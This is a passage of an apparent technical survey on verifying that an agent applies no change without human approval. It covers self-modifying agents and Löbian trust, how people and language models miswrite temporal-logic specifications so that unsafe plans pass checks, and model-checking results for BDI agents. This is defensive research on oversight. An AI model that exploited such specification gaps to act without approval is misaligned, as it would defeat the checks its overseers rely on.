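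The company still has to assume $L(t)$ for every $t$. Fallenstein and Kumar note that one can construct a model of HOL in which this holds by assuming a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger but fairly common assumption in set theory. The safety of a server then depends on assumptions about enormous infinite sets, but these are probably not the weakest point of the method. Set theorists have worked with strongly inaccessible cardinals for decades without finding a contradiction, whereas the definition of $\mathit{Safe}$ would be new for each system.

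### How far the Botworld project got

The 2015 work provides the principle but not an agent that uses it. An external reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project noted that nobody seemed to have explored a concrete case of a self-updating program, and that the approach might fail at scale in ways that are hard to predict. Fallenstein and Kumar also did not appear to have built a program inside HOL that checks inner HOL proofs, which such an agent would need. Soares agreed and wrote that a follow-on project was making slow progress.

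According to the Future of Life Institute's page for Kumar's grant, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, existing software did not support self-referential reasoning well enough to make the proposed solutions easy to study. The grant was to fund a toy model of agents that reason about changes to themselves.

The toy model was Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. The task was to construct a robot that can turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design. "Safe" might mean that a certain other robot survives. In this design, a suggester, which may be complicated and untrustworthy, proposes an action and a proof that the action is no worse than a default. A simple verifier checks the proof, then performs the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default if it is not. A language model could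 serve as the suggester, since the safety argument relies only on the verifier.

Kumar and Fallenstein (January 2017) reported in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* that they had formalised Botworld and designed the suggester and verifier. They had proved only part of the claim that this design works correctly, and the library for the stronger reflection principle was unfinished. They estimated that a self-improving Botworld agent would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the tools it needed.

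Some of the difficulties came from those tools. A verified way to execute new code in the project's programming language was still a research problem, so the verifier could not run a suggester received as data. The suggester's code had to be inserted into the verifier's program instead. The suggester's proofs also had to contain many definitions, including a complete internal copy of Botworld, and the running time of the 2015 reflection library grew faster than the number of definitions. The four-year estimate predates AI systems that write formal proofs. Such systems might shorten the proof work but would not by themselves remove these difficulties.

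### Whether agents need proofs about themselves

Several of the Open Philanthropy Project's internal reviewers doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter for real AI systems. One expected agents to rely on heuristics and to use logic only where it is useful. Another thought that an agent could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence that people use, without proving anything. Soares agreed that people probably could not prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. But he argued that heuristics that approximate an unworkable method would probably not work well either, and that similar paradoxes arise outside logic.

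Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explore replacing proof with probability. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their framework, an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when given the opportunity. They prove that agents have this trust if they choose a complete policy at the start to maximise expected utility. The main assumption is that only the agent's outward behaviour affects the result. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

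Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later decision. They also prove a version for agents that decide step by step, but it assumes that the agent's separate decisions fit together well, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches. Even a finished theorem of this kind would be weaker than R1. It would show that the agent has no motive to remove the approval check, given its own beliefs and goals, but those beliefs might be wrong and the check might be faulty from the start.

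## Whether a formula says what its author meant

A proof of R1 establishes only the formula written for R1. If that formula means something other than R1, the proof may be flawless and still give the company no information about unapproved changes. Dantas and colleagues call the result false assurance, because a model checker with a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan.

### Three wrong versions of R1

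R1 says that the agent applies no change before approval. With $\Box$ again meaning "always" and $\mathcal{W}$ the weak until, an engineer might translate this almost word for word:

$$\text{(a)}\quad \neg\mathit{applied}\ \mathcal{W}\ \mathit{approved}.$$

Suppose the agent records an approval in a variable and never clears it. One of its runs is *idle, waiting, approved, applied, idle, waiting, applied*, after which the agent stays in *idle*. The second change has no approval, but (a) is still true of the run because the first approval satisfied it permanently, and a model checker would pass this agent.

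The engineer might then notice that "always" is missing and put it in front:

$$\text{(b)}\quad \Box(\neg\mathit{applied}\ \mathcal{W}\ \mathit{approved}).$$

The part in brackets now has to hold at every moment, including when the system is in *applied*. In the five-state model, *approved* and *applied* are different states, so at that moment both $\mathit{approved}$ and $\neg\mathit{applied}$ are false. Formula (b) therefore rejects the correct run *idle, waiting, approved, applied*, and only an agent that never applies anything satisfies it. An engineer who checks a working agent will see a counterexample and find the mistake, but if a bug prevents the agent from ever applying a change, the check succeeds.

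The LTL version of R1 given earlier avoids both mistakes in the five-state model:

$$\text{(c)}\quad \Box(\mathit{idle} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{applied}\ \mathcal{W}\ \mathit{approved})).$$

Formula (c) is correct only while approvals are final. If the approver can withdraw an approval, the model needs a state *withdrawn*, and the run *idle, waiting, approved, withdrawn, applied* satisfies (c). This run also satisfies the English sentence read literally, since an approval came before the change. The company surely wants to forbid this run, and can do so by adding $\Box(\mathit{withdrawn} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{applied}\ \mathcal{W}\ \mathit{approved}))$, which requires a new approval before the change can be applied after a withdrawal.

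Formulas (a) and (c) are more dangerous than (b) because they require too little. Making a formula too strict usually causes the model checker to report a violation, but making it too weak does not.

### How well people read and write temporal formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people misunderstand LTL. The work began after a speaker at a research colloquium made a mistake in a short introduction to LTL and nobody in the audience spotted it. In the first round, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote and answered questions. Three later rounds used the questions that had revealed the most misconceptions. Most of these questions were about a locomotive or a panel with three coloured lights. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. The table shows the share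 of translations that were wrong.

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Every group had more trouble writing formulas than reading them. The most common writing error was leaving out "always", which is the mistake in (a). When reading, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 mistook "until" for its weak version. A reader who makes this mistake would accept (c) with $\mathcal{U}$ in place of $\mathcal{W}$. But an agent that behaves perfectly violates that formula if the approver refuses every request, as in the run *idle, waiting, refused, idle, waiting, refused* and so on.

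The error rates probably overstate how often people get an average requirement wrong, because Greenman and colleagues had selected questions that caused trouble. However, the formulas were much shorter than many real specifications. Some wrong answers came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it switches from off to on, and 18 answers from the 57 students were right under a reading the researchers had not intended.

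The company also has to judge whether its requirements together rule out everything it fears. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested something close to this with 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical quantities and time limits to operators like those of LTL. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

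On average, the participants got 13.6 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The participants tended to answer "valid", getting most of the valid specifications right and most of those that allowed a loss wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan. A reader who tests (a) only on the normal run *idle, waiting, approved, applied* would accept it for the same reason.

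Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28). The 13 participants who had it were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. Participants had to reason about moves on a grid as well as understand the formula, so the 45% figure does not measure reading alone. It still counts against the common claim that temporal logic specifications are interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but the authors.

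### Where the figure of 24.8% to 34.2% comes from

If people write formulas poorly, a language model might write them instead. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for language-model agents. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input language for planning programs, were semantically correct.

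The benchmark *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) pairs 145,918 PDDL problems with English descriptions. The problems come from three simple domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. To compare a model's answer with the reference, a program turns both into graphs of objects and facts, adds any goal facts that the stated ones imply, and tests whether the graphs have the same structure. It can therefore accept a correct answer whose wording differs from the reference.

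When OpenAI's GPT-4o was given no examples, 96.1% of its outputs could be read by a PDDL parser and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right one. Google's Gemma 2 27B described the right problem in 34.2% of cases after fine-tuning. Many of the errors had little to do with understanding the task. Two of the domains do not assign types to objects, but the models kept adding types, presumably because PDDL files elsewhere often have them. Zuo and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably when they ignored the added types.

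The figure is also weak evidence about requirements like R1. A PDDL problem of this kind lists the facts at the start and the facts wanted at the end, whereas R1 is about the order of events in between.

### Results with newer models

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran GPT-4.1 mini on 60 Planetarium problems and let it revise its answers twice. It matched the reference in 26.7% of them without a worked example and 41.7% with one. On a second benchmark with the same three kinds of task, it matched 84.2% without an example and 71.4% with one. Fixed templates generate that benchmark's English descriptions from the PDDL, so the descriptions already follow the structure of the answer. How the English is written may therefore matter as much as which model translates it.

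Rosa and colleagues also tested checks that a company could run without a reference answer. The model's output had to parse, fit the domain and lead to a valid plan, and a second language model had to accept it as faithful to the description. With a worked example, 58.3% of the Planetarium outputs passed all of these checks, but about a third of those did not match the reference. The researchers inspected 24 outputs by hand and agreed with the second model on only 13. It had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. Rosa and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, whose outputs often passed the checks but matched the reference less reliably.

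*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports more favourable results. With GPT-5.4, its system solved every problem in three of four sets of planning tasks and over 90% in the fourth. These results measure whether the final plan works. A working plan shows that the translation was good enough for that task, but the translation may still have lost a restriction that the plan happened to respect.

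Results for LTL vary even more. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. One wrong formula required an output to be set as soon as the system entered a certain mode, which the requirement did not demand. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), the same model got 8.3% right, or 14.7% with five examples, mainly because its proposition names did not match the ones supplied. A company could catch most of these mismatches automatically. Both results are for a 2024 model.

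*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect results on most of its benchmark. Models did well when they could split a requirement into a trigger, a response and a period of time. They repeatedly failed on two requirements, and a requirement's apparent difficulty did not always predict their performance. Some scores count a requirement as solved if any of several attempts is correct, which helps the company only if it can recognise the correct one.

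Judging a translation is even harder for requirements about ability, like R4. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses language models to judge translations into ATL, after checking their judgments against an expert audit. A formal comparison would have to evaluate both formulas in the same game model, and the English request does not supply one. A correct translation may also use different names for the agents and propositions.

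### Asking about runs instead of formulas

The engineer who cannot tell (a) from (c) can easily say whether the agent may apply a second change without approval. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, build a method on this. Their program works with LTL on finite runs and proceeds as follows:

1. The user labels a few runs as acceptable or unacceptable.
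2. The program collects all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels.
3. It takes its current best formula and a rival, and looks for a run on which they disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent and it drops the rival.
4. Otherwise the user labels that run, and the program discards every formula that disagrees with the new label.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no rival is left.

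For R1, the program might compare (a) with (c) and show the engineer the run *idle, waiting, approved, applied, idle, waiting, applied*. The engineer rejects the run, which rules out (a). The program can also ask in plain English whether something required is missing, and use the answer to decide which formulas to try first.

The program will end with a formula equivalent to the intended one if the intended formula is among the candidates, the answers are correct, and the program compares all rivals. It always did so in tests with 36 target formulas and up to 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial runs, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when runs could be any sequence of events, and 2.5 when runs had to be possible in a given environment.

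A program that already knew the target gave all the answers in these tests. Roy and Huang have not shown that people can label runs reliably, although judging one concrete run is probably easier than the task that Siu and colleagues set. The method also depends on the list of propositions. If the list omits $\mathit{withdrawn}$, no run can represent a withdrawal, and the program will return (c) without indicating that anything is missing.

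Dantas and colleagues describe other interactive tools, such as nl2spec and ClarifySTL, which ask the user about ambiguous parts of a requirement. They conclude that these tools reduce errors but do not guarantee that the formula has the right meaning.

### What this implies for the choice of logic

The version of R1 in ordinary mathematics, $\mathit{done} \subseteq \mathit{ok}$, has no "until" to misread, as its advocates can point out. However, the structured proof already showed that withdrawals can make it false, and a withdrawal after the change does so even though the agent did nothing wrong.

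The closest evidence on reading mathematics concerns Z, the notation based on set theory that Luck and d'Inverno used for agents. Siu and colleagues summarise experiments by Vinter in which computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a formula referred to real things. In another study they cite, students on a specification course interpreted 89% of symbols correctly, but only 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues also showed participants some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats.

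Even researchers who knew LTL got 28% of the written formulas wrong, so the results do not support the idea that having few operators makes a logic easy to use correctly. A small logic does help people find the mistakes. A program can always decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent and, if they are not, produce a run that satisfies only one of them, as Roy and Huang's method requires. No algorithm can do this for every pair of formulas in HOL.

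A designer can also restrict the language further, to fixed patterns that users fill in. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) does this in an interface that lets laypeople ask about an agent's behaviour, because it considers full temporal logic on finite runs too hard to teach. The company could have an expert translate and test a pattern such as "no X before Y, counting afresh from each Z" once, then offer it to its engineers. This would prevent (a) and (b), but the engineer would still have to think of withdrawals.

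To expose an agent that satisfies (b), the company can try to prove in a proof assistant that the agent eventually applies an approved change. A model checker can run the same test on a finite model. Using several formalisms lets each requirement stay close to its original wording, but it also means more notations in which to make mistakes.

Neither Greenman and colleagues nor Siu and colleagues compared temporal logic with prose mathematics or HOL. A direct test would give similar groups of engineers the same flawed requirement, each group in a different notation, and count how many in each group notice that it lets the agent act on a withdrawn approval.

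## How the methods performed on hand-programmed agents

A correct formula is useful only if somebody can check it against an agent. Much of the evidence on how well such checking works comes from agents with hand-written rules. The published cases are small and many of the timings are old, so how checking time grows from one case to the next matters more than the absolute figures.

### AgentSpeak programs in two model checkers

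AgentSpeak is a BDI programming language designed by Anand Rao. A program consists of initial beliefs and plans, and each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. A minimal maintenance agent needs two plans:

```
+request(C)  : true       <- ask(C).
+approved(C) : request(C) <- apply(C).
```

When the agent comes to believe that change C is requested, it asks the approver. When it comes to believe that C is approved, and also believes that C is requested, it applies C.

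In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues automatically translated agent programs into input for two existing model checkers, SPIN and Java PathFinder (JPF). SPIN checks models written in Promela, a language for describing communicating processes. JPF explores every path through a compiled Java program. The programmer has to write the agents' environment by hand, as a Promela process or a Java class.

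The programmer also limits how many beliefs, pending events and messages an agent can hold, to keep the number of states finite. If an agent exceeds one of these limits in SPIN, the check stops with an error. The Java version does not need most of the limits in advance, but a data structure that keeps growing will make the search impractical.

The property language is LTL without "next", plus four operators that refer to the agent's data:

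- $\mathit{Bel}\,\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is in the agent's belief base.
- $\mathit{Int}\,\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is a goal for which the agent has already chosen a plan, even if that plan is suspended.
- $\mathit{Des}\,\varphi$ is true if the agent intends $\varphi$, or if $\varphi$ is a goal still waiting for a plan.
- $\mathit{Does}\,a$ is true if the agent has requested action $a$ and the environment will carry it out next.

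The translator replaces each operator with a test on the agent's data, which leaves an ordinary LTL formula. As in GOAL, the mental operators therefore have a definite meaning for a given program. The price is that $\mathit{Bel}$, $\mathit{Des}$ and $\mathit{Int}$ apply only to single facts, so one cannot write "the agent believes that it intends to apply the change". There are no variables for changes either, and the company would need a separate formula for each change:

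$$\Box(\mathit{Does}_{\mathit{agent}}\,\mathit{apply}(c_1) \rightarrow \mathit{Bel}_{\mathit{agent}}\,\mathit{approved}(c_1)).$$

The two-plan program can violate this formula if the approver may withdraw an approval. SPIN checks every order in which the agent and the environment can take their steps. In one order, the agent requests the action, the approver withdraws the approval, the agent updates its beliefs, and then the environment applies the change. A stricter condition on the second plan would not prevent this, because the agent tests the condition only when it chooses the plan.

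### The cleaning robots

Bordini and colleagues' example has two robots on a five-by-five grid. One, the collector, searches for garbage, carries each piece to an incinerator and resumes its search where it left off. The other stays at the incinerator and burns the garbage. The collector's arm may fail to pick up a piece, but never more than twice.

Both model checkers confirmed five of the six properties that Bordini and colleagues had written. The remaining one was

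$$\Box(\mathit{Bel}_{\mathit{collector}}\,\mathit{garbage\_here} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{garbage\_at\_incinerator}).$$

Model checking exposed a mistake in one formula rather than in the program. The formula required that whenever the collector believes there is garbage where it is standing, there will later be garbage at the incinerator. This fails if the collector has just delivered the last piece and the burner destroys it immediately. Until the collector updates its beliefs, it still believes there is garbage where it is standing, although there will never be garbage at the incinerator again. Model checking also exposed ordinary programming errors. In an earlier version, the collector reacted to garbage it passed while it was already carrying a piece.

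The published figures are for checking one property, that the collector eventually intends to resume its search while believing it is searching. In the first three rows, the garbage is in random places.

| | SPIN | Java PathFinder |
|---|---|---|
| States | 333,413 | 236,946 |
| Memory | 211 MB | 367 MB |
| Time | 66 seconds | 18 hours 49 minutes |
| Time with garbage in two fixed places | 5 seconds | 77 seconds |

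JPF took about a thousand times as long as SPIN, although it visited fewer states. JPF works on the compiled code of a complete Java program, while SPIN works on a more abstract model. Allowing garbage anywhere on the grid multiplied SPIN's time by about 13 and JPF's by almost 900. Bordini and colleagues used preliminary translations and an old version of JPF, and they expected a specialised version to be at least ten times faster. A tenfold gain would still leave JPF about a hundred times slower than SPIN on this example. They continued with Java because many real agents combine AgentSpeak with ordinary Java code, which JPF could in principle check as well.

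### Checking only the agent's choices

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, check the agent program itself. They write agents in Gwendolen, another BDI language, and run its interpreter inside an extended version of JPF. This removes the risk that a translation into a modelling language changes the agent's behaviour. However, they no longer ask whether the agent keeps the world safe. Instead of $\Box\neg\mathit{bad}$, they check

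$$\Box\,B_{\mathit{agent}}\,\neg\mathit{bad},$$

which says that the agent always believes that nothing bad is the case.

They give two reasons for this change. First, a model of the real world contains many assumptions that are hard to extract from its code, so users may not realise what a guarantee depends on. Second, an autonomous system often replaces a human pilot or operator, and people then want to know whether it would make the same decisions as the operator, given the same information.

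Whenever the agent acts, the model checker therefore tries every combination of the perceptions and messages that the programmer has listed, including combinations that make little sense. For the cruise control described below, one combination had the driver braking and accelerating at the same time. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report this.

The company would argue from the agent's beliefs back to R1 in three steps. Here $A\,\mathit{apply}$ means that the last action to change the environment was the agent applying the change.

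1. The model checker establishes $\Box(A\,\mathit{apply} \rightarrow B\,\mathit{ok})$ for the agent program.
2. The company assumes $\Box(B\,\mathit{ok} \rightarrow \mathit{ok})$, that the agent believes in an approval only if there is one.
3. Together these give $\Box(A\,\mathit{apply} \rightarrow \mathit{ok})$.

The assumption in step 2 corresponds to $\mathit{inb} \subseteq \mathit{ok}$, the part of the invariant that the hand proof of R1 needed for the inbox. If somebody can forge an approval, the assumption is false and the model checker's result does not protect the company. An agent that mistakenly starts out believing every change has approval would also pass step 1. The method leaves out a large part of the problem but makes that part explicit, so somebody can examine it separately.

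### Rescue robots, cars and satellites

In the simplest case study, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. The model checker established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues then added the assumptions that the sensors and motors work and that the person stays in one place, and an automatic prover derived that the robot finds the person. The derivation fails without the last assumption, because someone who keeps moving may never be in the same square as the robot. A conventional model with the person in a fixed square would have made the same assumption without stating it.

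A second robot removes the rubble. Dennis and colleagues checked each robot separately, then combined the results, assuming that messages between the robots arrive. They showed that whenever the searching robot believes it has found the person, the lifting robot eventually believes that the person is free. Checking the robots separately keeps the number of states down because the model checker doesn't have to explore their combined states. The company could use the same method for its agent and an automated approver.

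The cruise-control study combined a theorem prover's results on the differential equations for the cars' motion with model checking of the agent's decisions. Loos and colleagues had already used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to derive a safe distance between cars and prove that keeping to it prevents collisions. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit, and a version that follows the British rules for overtaking. They used a model checker to verify that the agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe, and changes lanes only if it believes that doing so is safe. The combined argument still assumes that the car calculates the safe distance correctly.

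The satellite study is the best evidence that the method is useful, because the engineers had not written the code with verification in mind. They had already tested it in simulation and on physical test equipment, but model checking showed that the agent lacked plans for some rapid changes, such as a thruster reporting a fault again just after a successful repair. Dennis and colleagues added the missing plans. The table shows the computing resources used by some of their checks on the final code, run on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The checks concern different properties.

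| What the check covered | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, one thruster may break | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may break | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Leader of four satellites, one formation | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
| Leader of four satellites, changing formation | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The result in the third row was only that the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. Dennis and colleagues also wanted to show that it reaches its position after repairing a fault. They could do this when one particular thruster might break, but when any of the three might break, the automaton became too large to construct in a reasonable time. They call the technology "very *slow*" and name this as the most urgent problem.

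Faster computers help little against this kind of state explosion. Each open change doubles the number of approval combinations to check when the maintenance agent acts, so a computer ten times as fast can handle only about three more open changes in the same time.

### Knowledge and time in MCMAS

None of these tools can check R3 as the company wrote it. Their belief operators look up what the agent has stored, whereas knowledge depends on which other situations would look the same to the agent. MCMAS, a model checker for interpreted systems, makes this comparison. The designer lists each agent's local states and actions, its protocol, and the rules by which its local state changes. MCMAS finds the states in which $K\varphi$ is true as follows:

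1. It finds all reachable states in which $\varphi$ is false.
2. It adds every state that looks the same to the agent as one of these.
3. $K\varphi$ is true in all the reachable states that remain.

For $K\,\mathit{ok}$ in the earlier model for R3, step 1 finds (idle, none) and (waiting, none), and step 2 adds (waiting, yes). The agent knows of the approval in the remaining states, (told, yes) and (applied, yes).

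MCMAS carries out these steps on ordered binary decision diagrams, so it handles whole sets of states at once. A set of $m$ true-or-false variables can encode $2^m$ states, so 120 variables are enough for the $10^{36}$ states of the dining cryptographers. For a fixed order of the variables, each set of states has exactly one diagram, so it is easy to check whether two sets are equal.

Lomuscio and Penczek also describe bounded model checking, which is designed for finding violations. It translates the question of whether a violation occurs within $k$ steps into a formula of propositional logic, then runs a program that looks for an assignment satisfying the formula. If no such assignment exists, it increases $k$. Demonstrating a violation of R3 requires two paths. For the impatient agent, which tries to apply a change while still waiting, one path leads through (waiting, yes) to (applied,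 yes). The other leads to (waiting, none) and shows that the agent could not tell in (waiting, yes) whether it had approval.

The company would have to write the MCMAS model by hand, and the model might not match the program. Dennis and colleagues have investigated using their tool to generate models from agent programs for SPIN, MCMAS and other checkers. Generating the model this way would let the company check R3 for the agent it actually runs, although the slow tool would still have to run the program.

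### Automatic proofs about foraging robots

In 2009, Behdenna, Dixon and Fisher, in *Deductive verification of simple foraging robotic behaviours*, tried automatic theorem proving instead of model checking. Their robots leave a nest, search for food, bring it back and rest. Each robot is always in one of nine phases, and LTL formulas describe how it moves between them. For example,

$$\Box(\mathit{resting} \land \mathit{rest\_over} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\mathit{leaving})$$

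says that a robot leaves the nest as soon as its resting time is over. To prove that a requirement $P$ follows from the whole description $S$, the prover TRP++ searches for a contradiction in $S \land \neg P$. It needs no help from a person once it has the formulas.

The result for a single robot was that it deposits food in the nest infinitely often. Much of this was already in the assumptions, one of which is that a searching robot will eventually find food before its search time runs out. In a variant of the model without such assumptions, a robot can return to the nest infinitely often without ever bringing food.

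The next table shows how proof times grew with the number of robots and pieces of food. The columns on the right give the times to prove that a particular robot deposits food at least once and that robots pick up every piece of food again and again.

| Robots | Pieces of food | States at most | A robot deposits food | Every piece is picked up repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 81 | 0.04 s | 1.8 s |
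| 2 | 2 | 1,296 | 0.3 s for robot 1, 5.3 s for robot 2 | 25 s |
| 2 | 3 | 5,184 | 0.8 s for robot 1, 84 s for robot 2 | more than 10 minutes |

These systems are tiny for a model checker, since SPIN handled 333,413 states in about a minute. The proof times were also hard for an engineer to predict. The two robots follow the same rules, but in the largest case the proof for robot 2 took 100 times as long as the proof for robot 1.

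Counting also slowed verification. Behdenna and colleagues gave a single robot counters for its energy and its time spent searching and returning, with values of at most ten. Proving that the robot deposits food then took 4.6 seconds instead of 0.02. R5 would need counters of this kind for its ten-minute limit.

One variation resembles a problem with R2. In the original model, food reappears only after robots have brought every piece to the nest. When Behdenna and colleagues let each piece reappear immediately, they found with the prover that a robot could collect the same piece forever and never the other. A maintenance agent that always handles the newest request first could neglect an old one in the same way.

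### Arbitrarily many robots

To cover an unlimited number of robots, Behdenna and colleagues rewrote the description in first-order temporal logic, which has variables for robots:

$$\Box\,\forall x\,(\mathit{Robot}(x) \land \mathit{leaving}(x) \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\mathit{searching}(x)).$$

Full first-order temporal logic is undecidable, so the robot model used a restricted version in which a formula under a temporal operator may have at most one free variable. The prover TSPASS settled all eight sample questions about arbitrarily many robots in less than a second each, as long as the model ignored individual pieces of food.

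Adding food required the statement "robot $y$ keeps holding piece $x$ until it deposits it", which the restriction forbids because it has two variables under "next". Behdenna and colleagues therefore had to fix the number of pieces and describe each one separately. The same restriction would apply to the maintenance agent. It allows "a change that has approval keeps it" for any number of changes, because that statement has one variable, but forbids "the approval of change $x$ by approver $y$ remains valid", which has two.

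The other problem was speed. With two pieces of food, TSPASS answered 11 of 19 questions in under 1.2 seconds each and did not finish the other eight within ten minutes. In all 11, the formulas contradict one another. Behdenna and colleagues expect the formulas in the other eight to be satisfiable, which the prover can establish only by exhausting its search.

This is a serious drawback for verification. If a requirement $P$ is violated, then $S \land \neg P$ is satisfiable, so the prover may run for a long time when the agent has a fault. An engineer waiting for the result can't tell whether the requirement is violated or the proof is just slow. A model checker would return a counterexample.

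### Goal decomposition trees

A goal decomposition tree breaks the verification into small proofs, which avoids searching through states. The designer writes the agent's overall goal at the top and splits it into subgoals, such as "do A, then B" or "do A or B", until each remaining subgoal is a single action. Every goal has a formula that must be true once the agent achieves it. Each split produces a proof obligation, a formula that must be valid for the split to be correct, and a theorem prover can work on each obligation separately.

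For the maintenance agent, the top goal might be that change $c$ has an answer. The designer splits it into asking the approver and then acting on the reply, and splits the latter into applying $c$ after a yes and refusing it after a no. The obligations include:

- After the agent asks, there is a reply, and it is yes or no.
- After a yes, applying $c$ preserves $\mathit{done} \subseteq \mathit{ok}$.
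- Once the agent has applied or refused $c$, the change has an answer.

The first obligation cannot be proved if the approver may stay silent, so the designer has to add a time-out, as in the five-state model where R2 failed. Proving the second requires the assumption that a yes comes only from a real approval, the same assumption that Dennis and colleagues' method leaves open.

The number of proof obligations depends on the size of the tree, not on the number of states. But an obligation may involve sets or arithmetic that no prover can always handle, in which case a person has to help. The proofs are about the tree, so they apply to the running agent only if its program follows the tree.

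### Comparing the results

The table below covers the methods with measured cases, along with Jensen's proof about a GOAL agent in Isabelle/HOL.

| Method | Logic | What was checked | Automation | Largest case | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN (Bordini and colleagues) | LTL with belief, desire and intention | Promela model translated from the program | Automatic, with a hand-written environment | 333,413 states in 66 seconds | Fixed limits on the agent's data |
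| Java PathFinder (Bordini and colleagues) | The same | Java program translated from the agent program | The same | 236,946 states in almost 19 hours | Speed |
| Agent program checking (Dennis and colleagues) | LTL with belief, goals, intention and action | The program itself | Automatic, with inputs and assumptions chosen by hand | 16,609 states in 79 minutes | Covers only the agent's decisions |
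| Symbolic model checking, as in MCMAS (Lomuscio and Penczek) | CTL with knowledge | Hand-written model | Automatic | About $10^{36}$ states | No link to a program |
| TRP++ (Behdenna and colleagues) | LTL | Hand-written formulas | Automatic | Two robots and three pieces of food | Erratic and fast-growing proof times |
| TSPASS (Behdenna and colleagues) | Restricted first-order temporal logic | Hand-written formulas | Automatic | Any number of robots and two pieces of food | May not finish if a requirement fails |
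| GOAL in Isabelle/HOL (Jensen) | Higher-order logic | Description partly derived by hand | Largely manual proof, checked by machine | One agent with six mental states | Labour |

Only the two rows for Bordini and colleagues' work compare tools on the same task, and SPIN was far faster on it. The other rows can't be used to rank the methods. The $10^{36}$ states belong to a very regular protocol modelled by hand, whereas the 16,609 states came from running a real satellite program on arbitrary inputs. A proof about any number of robots has no state count. The tools also checked different kinds of claim, and a result about what an agent believes is weaker than one about what happens.

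The model checkers that ran actual program code covered far fewer states than those that worked on a model. The company could check a small part of the real agent's behaviour, check a large model that may differ from the agent, or do both, using the program checker for R1 and a model in MCMAS for R3.

The developers of these methods also chose the examples and reported the results, and Michael Fisher co-wrote the AgentSpeak, satellite and foraging-robot papers. The measurements show what people who know the tools well can do with them, but not how long an ordinary engineering team would need to write the environment, choose the inputs and state the assumptions.
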